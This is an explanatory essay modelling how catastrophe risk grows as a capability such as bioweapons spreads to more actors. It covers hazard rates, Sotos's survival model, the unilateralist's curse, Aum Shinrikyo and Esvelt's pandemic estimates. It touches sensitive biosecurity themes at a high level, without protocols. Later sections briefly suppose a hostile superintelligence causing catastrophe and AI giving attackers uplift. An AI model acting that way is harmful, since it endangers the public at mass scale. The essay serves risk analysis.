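# Cumulative risk as a dangerous capability spreads from a few actors to many

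## Actors, hazard rates and cumulative risk

Very few people have the power to decide alone to end modern civilisation. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counts about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biological weapons may become available to many more people. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would have access to the information any one of them would need to cause a new pandemic.

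How much the danger grows as a capability spreads from two governments to tens of thousands of individuals depends partly on politics, but we can estimate it with the same arithmetic that actuaries use for deaths and engineers use for the failure of parts. An actor is a person, group, company or state that can decide alone whether to use a capability. A holder is an actor that already has the capability in usable form, and diffusion is the growth in the number of holders over time. Somebody who knows how to make a virus but cannot grow it or spread it is not a holder, so the Geneva forecast, which concerns access to information, may overstate how many holders there will be.

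The count also depends on the catastrophe. Nine states have nuclear weapons, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and as far as anyone knows no non-state group has ever had one. At least nine actors can therefore destroy a city, while two, by Sotos's count, can end civilisation.

Treaties helped to keep those numbers low, and so did the difficulty of producing the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could have banned the research and confiscated the glass, but he expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities. The bomb in his scenario is no more powerful than a real one, but many more people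 can build it.

### Three factors in the hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a capability that many actors may hold, it splits into three factors:

h(t) = N(t) × a(t) × s(t)

N is the number of holders at time t. The factor a is the yearly rate at which a holder attempts to use the capability or has an accident with it, so it covers careless laboratories as well as terrorist groups. The factor s is the chance that an attempt or accident defeats the defences and causes the catastrophe.

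If 1,000 actors have the capability and each tries to cause a catastrophe on average once in 10,000 years, together they make an average of one attempt a decade. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the group causes a catastrophe about once in a thousand years, a hazard rate of 0.001 a year.

Some defences could count towards either of two factors. When police arrest a plotter early, they lower s if the plot already counts as an attempt and a if it doesn't. The product is the same either way, as long as nobody counts the arrest twice. Sotos uses two factors instead of three because he counts as holders only those whose attempt would succeed.

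### From a yearly hazard to a risk over decades

Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once within a stated period. Multiplying the yearly hazard by the number of years approximates it fairly well only when the result is small. A hazard of 0.1 a year for fifty years, for example, would give an impossible 500%. Working from the chance of survival avoids this problem.

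Cut the period into very short intervals of length dt. The chance of getting through one of them is 1 − h(t)dt. Surviving the whole period means getting through every interval, so the survival chances multiply. For a small number x, 1 − x is almost exactly e^(−x), and a product of such terms is e raised to minus the sum of all the x's. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral. Cumulative risk over T years is whatever survival leaves over:

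R(T) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

The integral is called the cumulative hazard, usually written H. Suppose a × s stays at one in a million per holder per year and the number of holders stays fixed for fifty years.

| Holders (N) | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative hazard over 50 years (H) | Cumulative risk over 50 years (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
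| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 99.3% |

Each holder, in every row, has about a one in 20,000 chance of causing the catastrophe in half a century, which most people would call harmless. When the total risk is low, a hundred times as many holders means very nearly a hundred times the risk. As holders become more numerous, the total risk levels off because it cannot exceed 100%.

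The 99.3% figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that a × s is known. If a × s is instead equally likely to be two in a million or zero, perhaps because the attack turns out not to work, its average is still one in a million. But the fifty-year risk with 100,000 holders falls to 50%, because the risk is almost 100% in the first case and zero in the second. With 1,000 holders, the same uncertainty lowers the risk only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Uncertainty about the rates matters most where the formula gives the highest risks.

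When the hazard changes over time, cumulative risk depends only on the total hazard. Ten years at 1% a year and a hundred years at 0.1% a year both give a cumulative hazard of 0.1 and a cumulative risk of 9.5%. A short danger window, a period when the hazard is raised because a capability has spread faster than defences against it, can therefore add as much to that total as a long, calmer period after it.

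### Terminal and repeatable harm

The formula for R accounts only for the first catastrophe. This suits terminal harm, such as extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers, because there is no second event to count. Most harm, however, is repeatable. For example, criminals can shut down a hospital's computers, and after the staff restore them, the same thing can happen again the next year.

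For repeatable harm, the expected number of events is more useful than cumulative risk, the chance of at least one event. The expected number equals H, provided that one event does not change the hazard of the next. The two measures are nearly equal while H is small, as the table shows for 10 or 1,000 holders, but they diverge as H grows. If the number of holders rose from 100,000 to 200,000, cumulative risk would rise only from 99.3% to 99.995%, while the expected number of catastrophes would double from five to ten.

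*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt into an expected yearly loss. The first three factors are similar to N, a and s, but the paper counts only people who are already mounting attacks, while N also includes holders who never will. The formula for a terminal catastrophe omits the fourth factor, damage, because a single event causes the whole loss.

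The two sorts of harm also differ in how much we can learn about them from experience. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, told Andy Fitch in an interview that humanity has done well by trial and error, but that this method cannot work for existential catastrophes because there is no next time. Existential catastrophes also rule out the usual statistics, since Ord reckoned that it might take a thousand tries to pin down the odds of an outcome that occurs once in a hundred. Ransomware attacks happen often enough that defenders can measure s and then reduce it, attack by attack. For a civilisation-ending pandemic, a and s will remain judgements from indirect evidence.

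There is no sharp border between catastrophes that can happen only once and those that can recur. Bostrom sets the threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A society could survive such a catastrophe and later suffer another. In his story of a nuclear weapon made from simple materials such as glass and a battery, cities are destroyed one at a time, and each loss can be followed by another. In the worse version, the losses add up until law and order break down entirely.

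### State risk and step risk

Some dangers, unlike those discussed so far, do not build up year by year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from moving into a new one. State risk accumulates with time spent in the condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when the transition starts, and a longer transition does not generally make it larger.

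Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice between them to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. Without it, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once but, if it succeeds, removes most of the daily risk.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries might verify limits on AI development, combines state risk and step risk in one hazard rate. The state term depends on how capable AI systems are at a given moment, and the step term is proportional to how fast their capability is rising. Adding up the step term over time gives a total that depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Gan (2026) writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower research therefore adds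 state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a full-speed climb carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, split equally between state hazard and step hazard, and either half alone would give a 50% chance. If the climb took twice as long at every level and nobody learned anything more about safety, the state half would double and the total risk would reach 87.5%. In the same calibration, however, one year of safety research cuts both kinds of hazard at every later level to about 36% of what they would have been. The 75% is not a measurement, and Gan, who starts from the same figure, calls his results a scenario built from risk judgments.

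Delaying superintelligent AI therefore trades a lower step risk for longer exposure to state risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of delay would reduce the step risk by about one percentage point, as researchers got better at controlling such systems. He put the natural state risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in a million a year. On those numbers, delay removes far more risk than it adds. Human-made dangers could reverse that result, above all the spread of technologies such as synthetic biology.

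A widely held capability is mostly a state risk, since the product N × a × s keeps adding to the cumulative hazard for as long as actors hold the capability. Diffusion can also create step risks, because a new holder may have an accident while learning to handle the capability, or a rival may attack before the new holder is ready. If each acquisition carries a small chance of catastrophe, a thousand acquisitions add a thousand such chances to the cumulative hazard, whether they take five years or fifty.

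### Why more holders can mean less risk

The table held a × s fixed while N grew. In practice all three can change, and their effects multiply, so if the number of holders, the rate of attempts and the chance of success each doubled, the hazard would be eight times as high. Murray and colleagues found signs of this in cybercrime. Seven of their nine models showed more expected damage when attackers used the AI systems of the time than when they used none. No single factor accounted for the increase, as AI increased both the number of attacks and their success. They advise against relying on the exact figures. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

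The factors can also change in opposite directions, so the hazard rate can fall even as the capability spreads. In the earlier example, 1,000 holders cause one catastrophe in a thousand years. If their number grows to 10,000 while vaccines, detection or repairs cut the chance of success from one in a hundred to one in two thousand, the hazard rate halves. Some of the new holders may even have built those defences. But defences may not keep pace with the spread. Bostrom allows that no protection may be possible against some technologies, in which case a world that has discovered them stays vulnerable unless it loses the ability to make them.

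The attempt rate, a, is harder to reason about because it is an average and can hide differences between holders. An average of one attempt per holder every 10,000 years, across 1,000 holders, could mean that every holder poses the same very small danger, or that 999 would never try and one tries every decade. Bostrom calls people at that extreme the "apocalyptic residual", actors who would do things that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Adding 999 more harmless holders to that second population would not change the hazard, but adding a single dangerous one would double it.

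## How risk grows with the number of independent actors

Sotos's 2018 model estimates how long a technical civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. Its two parameters are E, the number of people with that power (N in the hazard formula), and P, the chance that each of them ends civilisation in a given year, which combines a and s. The simplest form of the model assumes that P is the same for everyone, that E and P stay constant, and that no person's decision affects another's.

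### Survival with identical holders

As before, survival chances multiply. Each holder has a chance of 1 − P of doing no harm in a given year, so the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ny)

Setting S to one half gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(NP) when P is small. The mean is longer because a few lucky civilisations last a very long time, but it is always below 1/(NP).

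In one of Sotos's cases, 10,000 people can end civilisation, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. Any one of them would take ten million years, on average, to do it. Together, they create a 1% chance of catastrophe within about ten years and a 50% chance within about 700.

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) estimated N, the number of actors, by searching PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature, for people who had written on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found 1.56 million authors, of whom about 180,000 had five or more papers. If each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. He also estimated N by wealth instead of expertise. If the plague cost a billion dollars to make, 2,755 people and families could afford it, and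 the median would be 251 years. At $50 billion, only two dozen could, which by the same formula gives about 29,000 years.

The estimate depends almost entirely on what someone needs to have the capability, and having published five papers on genetic techniques is weak evidence that somebody could make a pandemic virus. If all 180,000 people had been able to make one since the end of 2015, with that one-in-a-million annual chance, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival suggests that the count or the chance is too high, but this is weak evidence, because people can make this check only in a world where civilisation survived.

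### When the number of holders keeps growing

With a fixed number of holders, the median survival time falls in proportion as N rises. Steady growth in N does something worse. If N grows at a rate g, the cumulative hazard after y years is NP(e^(gy) − 1)/g, where N is the number at the start. Setting this equal to ln 2 gives

median = ln(1 + gm)/g

where m is the median there would have been without growth. A civilisation with a 600-year median falls to just under 200 years if the number of holders grows by 1% a year, and to about 70 years at 5%.

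Growth also weakens the benefit of making each holder safer. Suppose that better screening or better mental health care cut P to a tenth. With a constant N, the 600-year median would become 6,000 years. With 1% growth, it would rise only from about 195 years to about 410, because the extra holders would eventually offset the lower P. This assumes that growth continues throughout, by which time there would be about sixty times as many holders as at the start. If growth stopped earlier, the same cut in P would delay the median further.

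Joshua Cooper had reached a bleaker conclusion in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe has so many places for them to arise. Cooper argues that any species able to build rockets also has the computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry. He thinks it does so almost at once, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everybody. In Sotos's terms, N becomes so large so soon that the species dies out at any plausible P.

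Sotos offers his model as an answer to the same puzzle, with a more gradual mechanism. In it, half of all civilisations fail within one median survival time, half of the rest fail within the next, and about one in 10^24 is left after 80 of these periods. But this result requires every civilisation to have roughly the same median survival time. If one in a million kept N or P close to zero, the surviving share would never fall much below one in a million. Cooper's claim about every species has the same weakness.

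### Unequal and correlated holders

Sotos's results assume that every molecular biologist has the same probability P of destroying civilisation, though these probabilities presumably differ. He remarks that such differences always lower the chance of survival, which would make his results optimistic. Whether he is right depends on what we know about the average P.

With 1,000 holders (N), an average yearly P of one in 10,000, and a period of ten years (y), N × P × y = 1.

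| What is known about the 1,000 holders | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|
| All have P = 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| Exactly one has P = 1 in 10, the rest have zero | 35% |
| Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being someone with P = 1 in 10, otherwise zero | 52% |
| P is the same for all, and equally likely to be zero or 1 in 5,000 | 57% |

Sotos was describing the fall from 37% to 35%. For a given average, a product of unequal survival chances is always smaller than a product of equal ones. The effect is slight and comes from measuring risk in whole years. A 10% chance in a year corresponds to a continuous hazard rate of about 10.5%. When risks are expressed as hazard rates, overall survival depends only on their total, however it is divided among the holders.

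In the 52% case, there is a 37% chance that the holders include no dangerous people, and then the group is safe for the whole ten years. If 1,000 new people replaced the holders every year, this advantage would disappear. The number of dangerous people would be drawn again each year, and the chance of survival would fall back to 37%.

The 57% comes from uncertainty that all the holders share, like the earlier doubt about whether an attack works. It is the average of a 100% and a 14% chance of survival, so Sotos's rule fails for this kind of uncertainty. Not knowing P does not make a civilisation safer, and one in the 14% case is less likely to survive than it would be with the known P.

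Sotos accounts for differences between known holders by counting someone with k times the usual P as k ordinary holders, which works well as long as nobody's yearly chance exceeds about 10%. The number of holders alone can therefore be a poor guide to risk. If the leaders of the United States and Russia each had a 1% yearly chance of starting a civilisation-ending war, together they would pose as much risk as 20,000 biologists with a yearly chance of one in a million each. If just one of the 2,755 billionaire families had a 15% yearly chance of releasing a plague, the median survival time would drop from 251 years to 4.2.

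The assumption that actors are independent is harder to defend than the assumption that they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Ten conspirators who need each other count as one actor. Copycats follow a first attacker, and a war or a new ideology can move many people at once. A state may hold back for fear of another's reply. Suppose that each of 100 actors has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period. If they act independently, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 63%. With the same individual chances, the risk is 1% if they would all act on the same occasion or not at all, and 100% if no two would ever act on the same occasion.

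When actors' risks rise and fall together, the total risk is lower only if each actor's average chance of causing a disaster stays the same, and a crisis usually raises that average. Suppose 10,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a normal year, and one year in twenty brings a crisis that multiplies that chance by a hundred. The average yearly risk that at least one of them causes a disaster is then 4.1%. That is lower than the 5.8% that would result if the same extra danger were spread evenly over the years, but much higher than the 1% risk without crises.

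Attempts can also all succeed or all fail for the same reason. Sotos counts only people whose attempt would work, so uncertainty about whether attempts can work is uncertainty about N. If no pathogen can end civilisation, his N for biology is zero, however many geneticists there are. His model also leaves out failed attempts. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the police or show the next attacker what to change, so P would not stay constant afterwards.

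### What one more actor adds

Each additional holder adds the same amount, P, to the hazard rate. Sotos nevertheless argues that a newcomer hardly matters when there are already many holders. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a P of one in a million per year, the median survival time is 231 years, and adding one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. Having ten times as many holders makes the newcomer's effect a hundred times smaller, because the newcomer reduces the median by a tenth as large a fraction, and the median is already a tenth as long.

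Measuring risk by the time until catastrophe exaggerates how quickly the effect of each additional actor shrinks. Over a fixed fifty years, the 3,001st biologist adds 0.0043 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and the 30,001st adds 0.0011, a fourfold difference instead of a hundredfold one. For repeatable harm, measured by the expected number of events, each additional biologist adds the same amount. No biologist between the 3,001st and the 30,000th shortens the time until catastrophe by more than 28 days, but together they shorten it by 208 years.

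Sotos uses the argument to play down the danger from superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. He treats it as one more entity able to set off catastrophes that humans can already set off. Even if its P were a hundred times a biologist's, it would count as only a hundred more biologists. He also argues that if 3,000 unrestrained people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a machine could add at most one percentage point.

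Sotos's own conversion is less reassuring if the superintelligence is hostile enough. At a P of 5% a year, which he considers generous, it would add as much risk as 50,000 biologists. In the world with 3,000 biologists, its arrival would cut the median survival time from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the same power are more likely and would come sooner. This forecast about biotechnology rests on the same rough count of people who could make a plague.

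The ceiling is also a poor guide to where effort should go. If vaccines and screening cut the 99% to 10%, a machine could add up to 90 percentage points, so reducing one danger makes the other matter more. And the comparison treats a collapse that leaves survivors the same as the extinction of everyone, although a plague made by a lone biologist and a machine that keeps acting after the plague might differ a good deal in which outcome they cause.

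Above all, treating an AI as holder number 3,001 assumes that it doesn't change N, P or the defences for the other 3,000. An AI that helped people attack would raise N or P for many of them, and one that designed vaccines might lower the chance that anybody succeeds. Sotos himself expects narrow software, expert in one field, to increase the number of people able to make a plague, and he thinks that is the greater danger. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives rough numbers for such a change. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from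 7% to 39%.

### Harm from well-meaning actors

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. He expected them to do little harm and to provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits, and it took only one who misjudged the result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate what happens when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. The member with the most optimistic estimate of the step's value decides whether it is taken, even if all of them want only the common good.

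In their model, a proposed act has a true value, which is negative if the act would do harm. Each actor sees that value plus a random error and goes ahead if the total looks positive. If p is the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make a harmful act look good, and the errors are independent, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, this gives a 4.9% chance that somebody acts if there are five actors, and 63% if there are a hundred. Actors in the paper's example are more error-prone. When the harm equals one standard deviation of their errors, each gets it wrong 16% of the time, so the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four actors. It is 97% with twenty, the number of countries in the paper's hypothetical case of cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols.

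The formula is Sotos's without y, but here p is the chance of misjudging one decision. Actors who have correctly left a dangerous virus unpublished do not make a new random error each year, so the risk grows when new people get the power to decide or when new decisions come up. The risk also need not always approach certainty. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that if errors have a maximum size and the harm is larger than that, no well-meaning actor will go ahead, however many there are. This exception presumably covers deliberately releasing a lethal plague, but it may not cover publishing the plague's genome.

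Both models apply to publication, since one well-meaning decision to publish can give many actors a dangerous capability. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept an important policy out of public view. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong to publish.

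Having many independent actors helps when the act is beneficial, because only one of them has to see its value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this to AI safety, arguing that if one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, others are likely to adopt it.

### Remedies, and how much they help

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less ready to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to compare evidence and reasons with the others, but that doesn't work when the disputed act is releasing dangerous information, because consulting everybody would release it.

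Actors who cannot communicate can still correct their own judgement by asking what the act would be worth if all the others had considered it and declined. Sensible bidders make a similar correction at auctions, where the winner is often whoever has most overestimated the prize. In the paper's example, true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead on any positive estimate, one of two actors should act only if their estimate reaches 0.54, and one of four only if it reaches 1.

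The actors can also keep their own opinions but hand the decision to a vote, to the law, or even to someone chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height, who is no more likely than the others to be an optimist. American microbiologists gave up the decision in this way in 1974. They stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. National laws help less with international dangers, because the decision then falls to the most permissive country.

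A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, offers a simple model for comparing these remedies. Suppose fifteen researchers must each decide whether to publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each researcher's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper will be published 99% of the time. A rational researcher would notice that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, which suggests that they all think the paper is harmful. But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, she could learn nothing about the others' views from their silence, and she should trust her own impression again. Under the stable strategy, each researcher with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time.

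With that strategy, harmful papers are published 43% of the time, and beneficial ones stay unpublished 18% of the time. Adding more researchers leaves the rate for harmful papers near 42% instead of pushing it towards 100%, so a large number of researchers makes harm certain only if they judge naively. A majority vote among the fifteen works much better than private caution, with an error rate under 2% for both kinds of paper. The post cites some evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions adjust for the overestimation problem. Those firms had money at stake and many auctions to learn from, unlike a scientist who decides once in a career whether to publish a dangerous result.

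### When actors share information

All these figures assume independent errors, but people in the same field read the same papers. If a hundred actors, each with a 1% chance of error, all rely on the same expert report, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody does harm is 1% instead of 63%. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance is about 23%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors have overlapping information and are unsure how many others there are, and that a model with both features would be far more complicated.

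Voting is less useful, though, when voters' errors share a source. In a comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, a reader imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. A majority vote would mostly reflect the guru's opinion. The reader advises people to form opinions independently but act on them jointly.

Like Bostrom and colleagues, the post raises the objection that history is full of people who were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that fear and deference may have held people back so much in the past that a bias towards action was useful. They doubt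 that this still holds in science, which now rewards originality. The post counters that dissenters still face plenty of pressure, and that where caution matters, as with weapons technology, people understand the danger and well-meaning loners play a minor part. The hydrogen bomb article is some evidence against that last claim. We can also learn little about irreversible actions from a historical record of mostly reversible ones.

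Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks how often it applies. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but he thinks one is very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. International negotiations are slow and tedious, and they make governments share their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are there to catch the problem. Armstrong would worry about the curse with new technologies, in poorly regulated fields, and with small chances of enormous harm, because these cases lack such a later check.

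His example of the last is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Colleagues with similar priorities did most of its safety reviews, using procedures designed for ordinary laboratory work. There is also little data on such rare disasters, so estimates depend on each person's model and differ widely. In the example with twenty actors, halving the spread of their errors would cut the chance that somebody goes ahead from 97% to 37%.

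## How many people have both the means and the intent

Almost any well-meaning actor can make a mistake, but a deliberate catastrophe requires someone who both wants mass death and is able to cause it. Very few people meet either condition. One skilled person might be enough to cause a catastrophe with biological weapons, so the risk depends on how many people meet both.

### The overlap between the able and the willing

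Suppose one person in a million would release a pandemic virus if they could, and that willingness is unrelated to skill. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about one in a thousand. If ten million people have it, ten of them are willing on average, and the chance that none are is about one in 22,000.

Willing people are probably less likely than others to have the skill. Learning to work with viruses takes years of study among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and people who get through it usually have a career to lose. If one person in a million is willing, and willing people are only a tenth as likely as others to have the skill, ten million skilled people would include about one willing person, instead of the ten expected if skill and willingness were unrelated.

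A tool that supplies the skill increases the number of able people and also weakens the negative link between ability and intent. Suppose 30,000 of the world's eight billion people have the skill through training, 8,000 people have the intent, and those with the intent are a tenth as likely as others to have the skill. The expected overlap is 0.003 people. Now suppose a tool gives the skill to one in a thousand people, whatever their training or motives. The number of able people grows about 270-fold, to eight million, but the expected overlap grows about 2,700-fold, to eight. Counting only able people would underestimate the increase in danger by a factor of ten.

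Means and intent can even be positively correlated, since someone set on an attack has a reason to learn how to carry one out. One person also doesn't need to have both, because a leader who intends an attack can recruit people with the skill.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten an apocalypse that only its members would survive. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

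In 1990 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult drove trucks past two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, and estimated that the cult had made 450 tonnes of the liquid. It had no effect on mice, or on a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the bacteria were apparently a harmless vaccine strain.

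Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least twelve people. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), writing that a trained chemist can follow the recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed at several steps. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain. If it had, it would have struggled to grow the strain, and its own members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. Its crude sprayers would then have reached few other people. Asahara himself decided that Americans talked up bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. But Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may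 be less inept.

Attempts to kill large numbers of people with biological agents are rare. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, knew of no group besides Aum that had made one. Bleek adds only the anthrax letters mailed to American media and Congress later in 2001. More people have shown interest in biological weapons than have tried to use them. For example, the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik recommended them in his manifesto, but there is no evidence that he ever had any.

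Two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often an attempt would succeed. Even if half of all such attempts caused mass casualties, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of the first two did.

### Tacit knowledge

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a task or watching others do it and cannot easily write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that a weapons programme's success depends on how well its members pass on such knowledge, and therefore on management, the organisation of work and the social setting. She finds the same obstacles in large state programmes, South Africa's smaller one and Aum's. Secrecy makes them worse, because people who are hiding cannot consult others freely.

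Secrecy hindered Aum's work in several ways. The group avoided the ordinary suppliers of bacteria, presumably because the police could have traced a purchase. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal, the group dismantled its laboratories because it expected a raid.

Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that technology removes the barrier. She argues, according to a George Mason University summary (2024), that experience in civilian biology does not easily turn into skill with weapons, and that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Olvera likewise argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from mentors and practice, which reading cannot replace. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position and argue that information technology has eroded parts of the barrier. For example, a video can show a hand movement that a written protocol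 leaves out.

### Esvelt's argument

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes much of the barrier has already gone. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he points out that scientists publish detailed protocols so that others can manage without tacit knowledge, and he thinks the protocols have broadly worked. A typical advance from a leading laboratory takes one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students. The price of gene-length synthetic DNA has fallen a thousandfold since 2002, and researchers share most virus genomes soon after discovery, so an attacker may not need a sample of the virus.

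He estimates that 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest protocols. American universities awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology over twenty years, and at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields have the same skills, for a total of 10,000. The United States trains about a third of the world's total, which brings the figure to 30,000. His estimate is a sixth of the number Sotos got by counting authors in PubMed, but it still assumes everyone with the right degree could do the work.

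In testimony to the US Congress, Esvelt (2021) said that no actor had a credible pandemic weapon yet, but he expected that thousands soon would. In his view, they lacked only the knowledge of which virus would start a new pandemic. One well-meaning laboratory could give them that knowledge by identifying such a virus and publishing its genome.

Few of the people who gain this capability would want to use it. Powerful governments have little use for a weapon that is slow and cannot be aimed. Extremists might use one for blackmail, but would have trouble proving that a new virus worked. Esvelt fears "zealots", who want the virus to kill people and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. He estimates there are over a thousand of them. His examples are Seiichi Endo, Aum's virologist, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematics professor turned bomber who hoped to bring down industrial society.

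Esvelt calls a 1% yearly chance that a zealot would release a published pandemic virus "quite conservative". Over fifty years, that compounds to a 39% risk. A second published virus would roughly double the yearly chance, although at some point attackers would have more published viruses to choose from than they could make.

Spread over 30,000 people, a risk of 1% a year is only one in three million each, but even that is hard to reach if skill and intent are unrelated. Among 1,000 zealots who are no more likely than anyone else to have the skill, the chance that even one has it is about 0.4%. Esvelt's figure therefore requires far more than 1,000 zealots, or zealots who seek the training. He expects some to do so, and thinks a modern Kaczynski would probably study virology. The estimate assumes a positive link between skill and intent, and the evidence for that link is a handful of biographies.

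Aum's failure is weaker evidence against Esvelt than it seems, because the cult used a toxin and a bacterium that do not spread from person to person. It therefore needed huge quantities and working sprayers, whereas a contagious virus spreads by itself. The lack of attacks since then is also inconclusive. Sceptics can attribute it to practical difficulty or to how few people want to kill millions, while Esvelt can say that nobody has yet known which virus to use. Esvelt himself does not consider a catastrophe especially likely, but he compares it to nuclear war as something too terrible to risk.

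### AI help with written questions

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could increase the number of people with the means by teaching and advising novices. Researchers call the resulting improvement in performance "uplift". Most tests of uplift use written questions, and AI does very well on these. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model tested scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. Virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%.

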